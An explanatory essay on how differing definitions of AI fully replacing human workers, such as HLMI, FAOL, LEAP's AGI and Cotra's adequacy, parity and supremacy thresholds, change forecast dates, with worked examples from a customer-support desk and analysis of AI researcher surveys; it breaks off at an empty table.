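# When AI Would Count as Having Fully Replaced Humans: Definitions and the Forecasts Drawn from Them

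## What a claim of full replacement has to specify

AI has fully replaced humans in a domain when AI systems do all the work that humans used to do there. The domain may be one field, such as AI research, or the whole economy. Forecasters predict when this will happen, usually calling it "full automation", "human-level AI", or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broadly human-level ability. Their dates range from the next few years to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they are also often predicting different events, which alone can move a date by decades.

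People can agree on how much work AI does and still disagree about whether it has replaced the staff. Suppose an internet provider gets 10,000 customer support queries a day, and AI answers 95% of them without human help. Staff handle the other 500, which include disputed bills, unexplained outages and closing the accounts of customers who have died. The finance director says AI has replaced the support staff because almost every customer now deals with a machine, but the shift manager disagrees because some staff still work each shift.

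Real desks are much like this one. Zendesk, which sells support software, believes its own AI agents can handle around 80% of queries without human help, according to The Star's *AI can now solve most customer support problems, Zendesk says* (2025). Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reported that more than 98% of users find the information they need through Erica, the bank's virtual assistant, and that call center volume had dropped significantly. Eleven months later, Bank of America (2026) announced an upgrade to another AI tool, which prompts more than 18,000 human representatives while they talk to clients.

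Survey answers also depend on the wording. In *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), a survey by the consultancy Roland Berger, 22% of respondents thought technology could take over most service requests, but only 4% thought it could fully replace human agents.

### Task or occupation

A task is one piece of work, while an occupation is a paid role made up of many tasks and responsibilities. The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". In its review of automation forecasts, the research group Epoch AI cites examples as small as moving an object or performing a calculation.

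Answering a query is one task in a customer support agent's occupation, which also includes deciding when to make an exception to the refund policy, telling the engineers that forty callers on one street have lost service, and training new hires. AI could answer every query without doing any of that other work.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives the example of radiologists. AI may read mammograms better than they do, but O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks, lists 26 other tasks for the job, including comforting a worried patient. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues also rated 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do all the necessary tasks. That finding reflects the machine learning of the time and is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but there is still a gap between doing some of a job's tasks and doing the whole job.

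Estimates of how much work is at risk of automation can depend on whether a study assesses whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations, extrapolated from the answers, and estimated that about 50% of US employment was at high risk of automation. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues started from the same scores but looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and estimated 9% across OECD countries. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different countries, but Epoch AI finds that task-based studies typically lowered the high-risk share.

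An occupation's tasks can change as AI takes some of them over, so a claim of full replacement can't rest on a fixed checklist. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns that once some tasks disappear, the remaining ones may expand and new ones may emerge. Economists also increasingly treat the set of tasks in a job as something firms choose. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes jobs as bundles of tasks whose boundaries depend on a tradeoff between specialization and coordination costs, which AI changes. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu add that labor markets price jobs rather than individual tasks, so AI's effect on a job depends heavily on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest.

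If the internet provider can easily separate routine queries from the rest, it keeps a small team of specialists. If people can only judge a strange bill after seeing a few thousand ordinary ones, separating the work is expensive, and AI may end up as the agents' assistant. A similar reshuffling of tasks is under way. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that 85% were expanding what their human agents do, while 31% had made or were planning frontline layoffs because of AI. So a claim that AI will do "all the tasks" of support agents also has to specify whether it means today's tasks or the ones agents will be doing by then.

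### Feasibility or adoption

Feasibility means machines could be built to do the work, while adoption means they are doing it. Suppose a trial shows that AI can settle disputed bills, but the provider's billing software is twenty years old and nobody will let an AI write to it. Replacement is then feasible but has not happened.

Most methods of predicting automation try to predict what work AI could feasibly do. Epoch AI points out that such predictions leave out costs, incentives and the reorganization of work, so they can differ greatly from what firms actually do, and that they are hard to falsify. Anyone can count the staff at a support desk, but whether AI could do their work is a matter for tests and argument until somebody tries it.

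Adoption probably trails feasibility in most cases, but it can also come first. *Human-Level AI* (2014), from the research project AI Impacts, describes a scenario in which AI replaces all hairdressers while giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Adoption is then complete, even though AI still can't cut hair as well as a person. The internet provider could do the same tomorrow by disconnecting the phones and leaving everything to a mediocre chatbot. Whether that counts as full replacement depends on how good the work has to be.

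### Which human, and at what price

A claim that AI is "as good as a human" has to specify which human. Suppose AI settles 80% of disputed bills to the customer's satisfaction, while the median agent settles 75%, an agent at the 90th percentile 85%, and the best agent on the desk 92%. AI is then better than the median agent but well short of the best one. The median agent is the natural comparison if the provider sends disputes to whoever is free, but that comparison is of little use if the provider saves disputes for its best agent.

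If "human-level" means matching humans across many occupations, it describes a standard that no individual human meets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) imagines giving a machine a vocational exam for every economically important job, and doubts that any single human could pass a long list of them. AI Impacts points out that a machine at least as good as a human at *each* skill would in practice be far better than humans at many of them.

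A claim of full replacement also has to specify how much the AI may cost. An agent who earns $30 an hour and needs 40 minutes for a hard case costs the provider $20. If AI needs $200 of computing to settle the same case, it matches the agent only if cost is ignored. AI Impacts thinks it is useful to define replacement both with and without a cost limit. AI that can do the work at any price matters for how people will react to it and whether it could cause destruction. For the labor market and economic growth, AI has to be about as cheap as the person.

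### How much of the work, and where

The provider also employs technicians who drive out to replace broken routers. If "support" includes them, the 95% figure leaves out a good part of the work, and full replacement also requires robots. A definition limited to mental work avoids this problem but excludes a large part of the economy.

The 95% figure is a share of queries. Suppose the routine queries used to take an agent six minutes each and the hard ones take 40. The 9,500 routine queries took 950 hours of work a day, and the 500 hard ones take about 333. AI has therefore taken over 95% of the queries but only 74% of the working time. If each agent works seven hours a day, the desk shrinks from about 183 people to about 48. The share depends on the unit, so someone who wants "AI does 95% of the work" to come true can pick the unit that reaches 95% first.

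Definitions also differ over whether they require "every" piece of work, "virtually all" of it or some stated share. AI Impacts considers "every" too strict because a few diners who still preferred human waiters would hardly matter, yet they would stop AI from ever replacing humans in all useful work. The preference for humans is much more common in customer support. In a survey of 3,566 customers by Gartner (2026), 87% said that companies using generative AI for service must offer access to a human agent, and from January 2027 a California law will give customers of large companies a right to one, as Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports. While that law stands, AI cannot handle "every" query at a large company's support desk in California, however good it becomes, though it could still handle "virtually all" of them.

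Finally, the claim has to specify whether it covers one company, a sector or the whole economy. The provider could eliminate its human agents by sending its 500 hard cases to a contractor abroad, but the support sector would still have as many people working on those cases as before. A claim about the whole economy is broader still, because agents who lose their jobs at the desk may find work that AI does not do.

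### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of judging AI by paid work owes most to Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he asked whether machines that reason and perceive would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

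The longest extract from that article, in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, includes a sample of the jobs Nilsson had in mind, among them financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson (2008) used the same sample in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides, and said it came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

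Nilsson settled some of the choices above. Physical work counts, since roofer's helper is on his list. The standard is acceptable work, which may be lower than the median worker's. He was less consistent about whether to measure jobs or tasks. His test is about jobs, but he wrote in the article's abstract that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quoted that sentence as a pragmatic goal for the field. Automating most tasks is far short of automating all jobs, as the example of radiologists shows.

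Nilsson also moved from adoption to feasibility within the same article. According to a footnote in MIRI's piece, he first required programs to perform the jobs, and later said it was enough to have the capability to automate them. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. No machine will take over a job that no longer exists, but we can still ask whether a machine could do it.

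### Median forecasts and the ordering rule

Forecasters usually give a median date for these events, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AGI on average a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A median of 2033 is a weaker claim than a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2033, because it leaves a 50% chance that AGI will arrive later or never. A forecaster who gives AGI a 45% chance of ever arriving has no median date.

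One rule connects forecasts of different events. If event A cannot happen without event B, then A can never be more probable than B by any date, so A's median cannot be earlier than B's. To see why, take any year, say 2040. Every possible future in which A has happened by 2040 is also one in which B has happened by 2040, which means

P(A by 2040) ≤ P(B by 2040),

and the same holds for any other year. By A's median date A has reached 50%. B must then be at 50% or more, so B's median falls on that date or before it.

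AI that can answer every query at a support desk can also answer 95% of them, so a forecaster whose median is 2031 for "every query" and 2034 for "95% of queries" has made a mistake, whatever the facts about AI. More generally, if a forecaster makes one part of the definition stricter and holds the rest fixed, the median can only stay the same or move later. AI cannot match the best agent before it matches the median one, or replace workers across a whole sector before it replaces them at a given firm within it. Similarly, adoption cannot come before feasibility if both are held to the same standard of quality, but customers may accept a cheaper, slightly worse haircut before AI can match a human barber.

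The rule does not apply when one definition is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities, which 80,000 Hours considers overly stringent, since an AI might do remote office jobs without them. But the definition does not require the ability to pursue long projects, so an AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Since neither event requires the other, a forecaster can consistently expect either one first. If one person forecasts the first event and another forecasts the second, their dates may differ by ten years without any disagreement between them. The rule also applies only to forecasts from one person, or from one group answering both questions, because different people can hold contradictory beliefs.

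A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition of replacement. The researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But they gave only a 20% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the automation of all occupations, by 2079. 80,000 Hours finds the gap hard to explain, because occupations are just bundles of tasks. If so, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the researchers should have given FAOL at least a 50% chance by 2047. They may have answered carelessly. Or, as 80,000 Hours also suggests, they may have pictured a world in which people keep working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even though machines are better at every task. In that case, their first answer was about feasibility and their second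 was about adoption.

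## Definitions that compare machines with workers

Most definitions of full replacement compare a machine with the person who does the work today. The machine has to do the work at least as well, and some definitions also limit what it may cost. Six of these definitions are common in forecasts, and their differences are easy to miss because several share a name.

### HLMI and FAOL

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about HLMI and FAOL since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that HLMI has arrived when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines must do every task without human help, which rules out an AI that passes its hard cases to staff, as the internet provider's does. They must also be both better and cheaper. If a human agent settles a disputed bill for $20, an AI that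 settles it better for $21 falls short. The definition doesn't specify which human workers the machine has to beat, and HLMI is a much higher bar if they include the best ones.

Two instructions to respondents make the definition of HLMI easier to meet. Respondents had to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, so a customer's wish to talk to a person does not count against a machine. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI can arrive before anyone has put the machines to work.

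FAOL applies the same standard to occupations. An occupation counts as fully automatable if unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The definition's last line calls an occupation's work "the task", which suggests that the researchers thought of an occupation as one big task.

### Four other definitions

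*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that replaced "every task" with more than 90% of the tasks in the O\*NET database. Machines must do these tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The definition ignores cost and excludes tasks that law or custom reserves for people. It is also abbreviated to HLMI, although it sets a much lower bar than the original.

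OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not specify whether to measure the work in hours, wages or tasks.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's AGI question requires a commercially available AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI may cost up to five times as much as the human. The comparison uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as AI helps people get better at their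 jobs. A footnote gives a shorter version, in which AI outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version is stricter, because one in ten professionals perform better than the 90th percentile.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) for an AI that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually ..." (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Its charts label this milestone "AGI", so LEAP, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project all use that word to mean different things.

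| Definition | How much work | Whom AI has to match or beat | Cost limit | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | "Human workers" | Cheaper than humans | Included |
| FAOL | Every occupation | "Human workers" | Cheaper than humans | Included |
| 2019 survey | Over 90% of O\*NET tasks | Median paid worker in 2019 | None | Included |
| OpenAI charter | "Most" valuable work | "Humans" | None | Not excluded |
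| LEAP | At least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Five times human cost | Excluded |
| TED-AI | "Virtually all" cognitive tasks | Top human experts | None | Excluded |

### Which definitions entail which

One definition entails another if AI that meets the first must also meet the second. A forecaster's median date for the first then cannot be earlier than their median date for the second.

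HLMI should entail FAOL, since an occupation is either one big task or a set of smaller ones. The reverse does not hold. Suppose an AI does a support agent's job better overall and at a tenth of the cost, but handles calls from bereaved customers worse than a person would. It has automated the occupation without outperforming people at every task. HLMI is therefore, if anything, slightly harder to achieve than FAOL and should arrive at the same time or later.

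HLMI would also satisfy the other four definitions, under two conditions. First, the "human workers" must include the best ones, because machines that beat only ordinary workers could still do worse than LEAP's professional or TED-AI's experts. Second, somebody must have built the machines and, for LEAP, be selling them, whereas HLMI requires only that somebody could build them. Satisfying any of the other four definitions would not guarantee HLMI, because each allows AI to fail at some of the work.

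LEAP's definition and the 2019 one both use the figure 90%, but AI could meet either without meeting the other. LEAP's doesn't require physical work, while the 2019 definition counts O\*NET's tasks, which include those of roofers and cooks. The 2019 definition also applies the percentage to all tasks together, while LEAP's applies it within each occupation. Suppose a database lists 1,000 occupations with 20 tasks each. Under the 2019 definition, AI could fail at just under 2,000 of the 20,000 tasks, including every task in 99 occupations. Under LEAP's, it could fail at no more than two tasks in any occupation.

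An AI could also be a TED-AI without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, or the reverse. A company's TED-AI might run only in its own data center and cost 50 times as much as the experts it matches, so it would fail LEAP's definition on both availability and cost. An AI that meets LEAP's definition might be on sale to everyone and beat nine professionals in ten but still lose to the best, so it would not be a TED-AI.

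Whether LEAP's AGI would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the economy's work is non-physical. If AI can do exactly 90% of non-physical work by value and no other work, it can do more than half of all work only if non-physical work makes up more than about 56% of the total (0.9 × 56% ≈ 50%).

### The objection to "virtually all"

"Virtually all" has no fixed meaning. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's update that the TED-AI definition is useless unless somebody specifies what "virtually" means, and compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. Reaching 99% of light speed takes about 50% more energy than reaching 98%, and reaching 99.9% takes three and a half times as much as reaching 99%. If the last few cognitive tasks get harder in the same way, two people could agree on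 everything about AI progress and still give very different dates for TED-AI, because one has 95% in mind and the other 99.9%.

The size of the problem depends on how fast AI masters the last tasks. Suppose the share of cognitive tasks that AI cannot do halves every year. AI then takes about 2.3 years to go from doing 95% of the tasks to 99%, and another 3.3 years to reach 99.9%. If the share halves every three months, going from 95% to 99.9% takes less than a year and a half. The objection is therefore serious for forecasters who expect some tasks to remain beyond AI for much longer than the rest, but "useless" is too strong for those who expect very rapid progress by that stage, such as those at the AI Futures Project.

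A percentage threshold helps only if readers know what it is a percentage of. The 2019 definition refers to O\*NET, so anyone can look up the tasks. LEAP's definition gives a percentage but no list of tasks, and a majority of the panel decides whether AI has reached the threshold.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best evidence that a definition's wording changes the forecast date comes from AI Impacts's 2023 survey. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 or a similar reward. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random subset of the questions, which yielded 1,714 usable answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 on full automation of labor (FAOL). Different people answered the two questions, so differing forecasts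 don't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the two groups' views similar on average.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs and averaged the curves. The table gives the years in which the average curve reached 10% and 50% in each of the three surveys.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
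|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

HLMI should come no earlier than FAOL, yet respondents in every survey expected it several decades earlier. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and of FAOL within 93. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI within four years and of FAOL within 14. The gap is much smaller at 10%, but FAOL is roughly three and a half to four times as distant as HLMI in both cases. Respondents who considered occupations therefore seem to have lengthened the whole timeline by a similar factor, rather than adding a fixed number of years.

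The safest reading of 2116 is "not for a very long time, and perhaps never". About half of the FAOL group gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their probabilities after 2073 are extrapolated from a fitted curve. The average is also sensitive to people who think FAOL will never happen. Suppose six of ten respondents are certain it will happen by 2050 and four are certain it never will. The average probability in 2050 is 60%, so the 50% date is 2050 or earlier. If two of the six switch to never, the average never rises above 40% and there is no 50% date. This sensitivity may partly explain why the FAOL date changed so much between surveys. Small samples may also have contributed, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

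Even so, the gap matters when citing the survey, because the data equally support "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" and "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2116." Most people who report the results mention only the first.

### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. They point to two differences between the questions: a clause about disruption and a series of questions about named occupations. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have taken the FAOL question to include adoption. The journal version omits both suggestions. Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something small and well defined.

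**Physical work.** Respondents may have associated "task" with mental work and "occupation" with jobs like plumbing and nursing, which would make FAOL depend on robots. This may explain some individual answers, but probably not most of the 69-year gap, because respondents did not generally treat physical work as the obstacle. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, which is sooner than HLMI. They expected truck driving to be automatable in about 12 years, and the job of AI researcher, which is mostly done at a desk, to be automatable later than that of surgeon. When Grace and colleagues asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. The respondents were AI researchers themselves, which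 may be partly why they expected this kind of work to last longest.

**Adoption.** "Full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to actual workers, so respondents may have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption. On this reading, they expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply by about 2047, but thought employers would keep hiring people for some jobs for another 69 years. In that case, the jobs they named as the last to be automated should have been ones where customers want a human. Instead they mostly named computing and science, where few customers care who does the work. Management and the arts came fourth and fifth, so the adoption reading may be partly right.

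**Disruption.** Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group was free to allow for wars and other catastrophes that might stop AI research. For this to explain the gap, respondents would have to be extremely pessimistic. A straight line between FAOL's 10% and 50% dates puts its probability at roughly 15% in 2047, when HLMI is at 50%. If the two are really the same event, and a disruption would end progress for good, then

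P(no disruption by 2047) ≈ 0.15 / 0.50 = 30%.

Respondents would have to think there was a 70% chance that a disaster would end AI progress within 24 years. Some may have thought so, but it is hard to believe this was the typical view.

A narrow reading of "task" fits the answers better. The respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, by about 2042. They expected the occupation of AI researcher to be automated later than any of the survey's 39 individual tasks, the last of which they put 27 years away. Writing papers is a large part of an AI researcher's job, but the job also includes choosing what to work on, supervising students and noticing when a project has gone wrong. People may not think of those as "tasks". If "every task" meant every well-defined assignment, HLMI could arrive decades before machines could take over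 whole jobs.

The examples may have encouraged this reading. Before the HLMI question, respondents estimated dates for four milestones from a list that included folding laundry, writing a history essay and playing Angry Birds. Collectively, they expected 33 of the 39 milestones within ten years. Someone who has just considered four such milestones may take "every task" to mean "everything of this kind". However, in the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the dates people gave for individual milestones and those they gave for human-level AI, which is some evidence against such a direct influence. That survey was small, and each person dated only three milestones, so it could have missed a modest influence.

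The answers contain another sign that "every task" did not mean every task. The last item on the list was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which respondents put at 27 years, three years after HLMI. Machines cannot be better than people at everything before they are better at one particular thing. Most of the HLMI group never saw the mathematics question, so they had no occasion to notice the conflict. (It is also debatable whether every such problem is within human ability, in which case failing to solve one might not count against HLMI.)

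The group asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) first had to estimate when four occupations would become automatable (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate its date, before giving a date for FAOL itself. Someone who had just written that mathematicians would not be automatable until 2100 could hardly say that every occupation would be automatable by 2050. The group asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not have to identify the hardest task.

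The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys supports this explanation. Among people who gave a year for each probability, the typical date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier and the date for FAOL about 38 years earlier. The date for AI researcher moved 22 years, surgeon six and retail salesperson three, while the date for truck driver hardly moved. FAOL seems to follow the date for whichever job people think is hardest to automate, as expected, because "all occupations" includes that job.

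A narrow reading of "task" and the search for a last occupation probably account for most of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. If so, the FAOL answers are better thought through in one respect, because the date when machines can do every task or occupation depends on the hardest one. But focusing on one hard example can also make people too pessimistic. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask half of an HLMI group to name the hardest task first, and see whether that half gives dates closer to 2116. They could also put both questions to the same people, who would then have to reconcile their answers.

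### How the question asks for a date

Some of the variation comes from how the question is asked rather than from the definition. Grace and colleagues gave all respondents the same definition of HLMI. They asked half of them in how many years HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

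The same effect appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts. A difference of 17 years is small next to the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL, but larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. Comparing two surveys therefore requires checking how each one asked for dates before concluding that opinions changed.

### When looser wording made little difference

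The 2019 survey gave a date of 2060, two years later than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues found for the original HLMI question when they reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method of averaging. Yet the 2019 milestone was substantially easier, because AI had to do only 90% of tasks, had to beat only the median worker, and could cost any amount. If respondents paid close attention to definitions, the easier milestone should have produced a much earlier date.

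Three years had passed and the respondents were different, so a shift in opinion might have hidden the effect. Zhang and colleagues could partly check this because they had also asked people who answered in 2016 the original question again. The forecast from those 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076. Within 2019, then, the strict question gave a later date (2076) than the loose one (2060), as expected. But the shift among the 49 was not statistically significant, and the group is too small to show whether the definition made a difference. The new wording also dropped the assumption of no disruption, which should have pushed dates later and may have offset some of the looser definition's effect.

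Together, the surveys suggest that respondents seem to imagine very capable AI and estimate when it will arrive, rather than adjusting their date for each part of a definition. Replacing "every" with "90%" may barely change what they imagine, while replacing "task" with "occupation" and asking about surgeons changes it completely. The large gap between the dates for HLMI and FAOL shows that wording affects the answers, but it does not show that each date is a considered forecast of the event defined.

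### An older case: 47% or 9% of jobs

The choice between tasks and occupations has changed estimates before. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation based on occupations, while Arntz and colleagues looked at workers' tasks and found 9% across several countries. Both studies defined high risk as a probability of at least 70%. Arntz and colleagues' figure for the United States alone was also 9%, so differences between countries explain little of the gap.

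Counting the jobs above a cutoff makes the result sensitive to how scores vary within an occupation. Suppose an occupation with 100 workers has an automation score of 75%. A study of occupations counts all 100 as high-risk. A study of individual workers might find that half spend their days on routine paperwork and score 90%, while the other half deal with clients and score 60%. The average is still 75%, but only 50 workers are above the cutoff. Arntz and colleagues found many workers like those in the second half, who did tasks that weren't evident from their occupation's title.

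In the AI Impacts surveys, people who considered occupations were more cautious, whereas here the study of occupations found far more automation. In both cases, the more cautious answer may have come from looking more closely at what workers do. A worker's own list of tasks is more detailed than a job title, and the job of a surgeon is more concrete than "every task". Neither occupations nor tasks consistently give earlier dates or higher percentages.

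### Newer forecasts

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), which asked for recent surveys, Grace wrote on July 30, 2025 that the results "should be out soon". In early January 2026, the front page of the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from the fourth survey, and the newest post was an October 2025 guide to the surveys' methodology. The 2023 figures are therefore still the usual reference, although they record what researchers thought when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

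Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events, also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

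These dates are conditional, so they must be adjusted before they can be compared with the AI Impacts dates. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and a 50% chance by 2050 if it comes at all, gives it a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks and puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Even so, "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence.

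The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in LEAP's earlier surveys, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. In the same spring survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the year-end forecast. This suggests that the experts' picture of current progress was out of date, though one underestimate about software is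 weak evidence about every non-physical occupation in 2050.

The superforecasters and the AI researchers both gave 2047, but for different milestones. The researchers' milestone, HLMI, includes physical work, allows no exceptions and has to be cheaper than people, so anyone who expects it by 2047 should expect the capabilities in LEAP's definition by then or sooner. The superforecasters gave 2047 for LEAP's easier milestone, and only on the assumption that it arrives this century. On a common definition, they would probably be more cautious than the researchers, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress.

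## Definitions that ask what would happen if the humans left

A sector can depend completely on its people even when machines do nearly all the work. Comparing AI with workers one task at a time can miss this, so some forecasters use a removal test, which measures replacement by how much output the whole sector would lose if its humans disappeared. The test doesn't require a list of tasks or a decision about whether AI must beat the median worker or the best one. Its weakness is that humans almost never disappear from a sector, so forecasters have to imagine the result.

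### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines three thresholds by asking what would happen if the humans left. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something, however little, without any humans. It reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the humans. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output.

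Farming has not reached adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Cotra thinks yields would also probably fall by well over 90% if people had to farm like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to more than 190% because people and machines need each other, so it makes little sense to divide a harvest into a human share and a machine share.

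AI reached supremacy in chess some time ago. Computers alone beat teams of humans and computers, so anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use only computers. A human with a computer partner can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the partner on every move.

Cotra's threshold for AI research lies somewhere between parity and supremacy. An earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, with predictions for 2026, counts AI research as (nearly) fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Progress that takes 12 months with the staff would then take less than 16 months without them (12 / 0.75). Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary". The same post suggests that human researchers at such a company might set broad goals while thousands of AI agents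 run the experiments. A company could therefore meet this definition while its human researchers still made progress noticeably faster.

Ryan Greenblatt sets a stricter standard in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He defines full automation as the point at which firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%, so 12 months of progress would take about 12 months and three weeks.

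### The test as a formula

Let H be the amount of human labor in a sector, A the amount of AI labor (adjusted for quality), and Y(H, A) the output they produce together. Then

loss from removing the humans = 1 − Y(0, A) / Y(H, A)

loss from removing the AI = 1 − Y(H, 0) / Y(H, A)

Adequacy means that Y(0, A) is greater than zero. Parity means that removing the AI would cause a larger loss than removing the humans. Since both loss formulas divide by Y(H, A), this happens exactly when Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0), meaning the AI alone would produce more than the humans alone, regardless of how well they work together. Supremacy means that Y(0, A) > Y(H, A), which makes the loss from removing the humans negative.

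A sector that has reached parity has also reached adequacy, because AI that outproduces the humans must produce something. A sector that has reached supremacy has also reached parity, as long as AI does not make the humans less productive. A forecaster's median dates should therefore come in the order adequacy, parity, supremacy, though some may coincide.

The 25% threshold has no fixed place in this order. In a laboratory where everyone spends most of the day waiting for experiments to finish, losing the humans might reduce progress by 20% and losing the AI by only 10%, because either group could keep the computers busy. The laboratory would pass the 25% threshold without reaching parity. Cotra describes the threshold as somewhat better than parity, which is probably right for AI research but depends on an assumption about how much the AI contributes by then.

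A simple function shows how the losses behave:

Y = (√H + √A)² = H + A + 2√(HA)

Working alone, the humans could produce H and the AI could produce A. The last term is the extra output they get from working together, which the sector loses if either group leaves. The results below fix human labor at H = 1.

| AI labor (A) | Output together | AI alone | Humans alone | Loss without humans | Loss without AI |
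|---|---|---|---|---|---|
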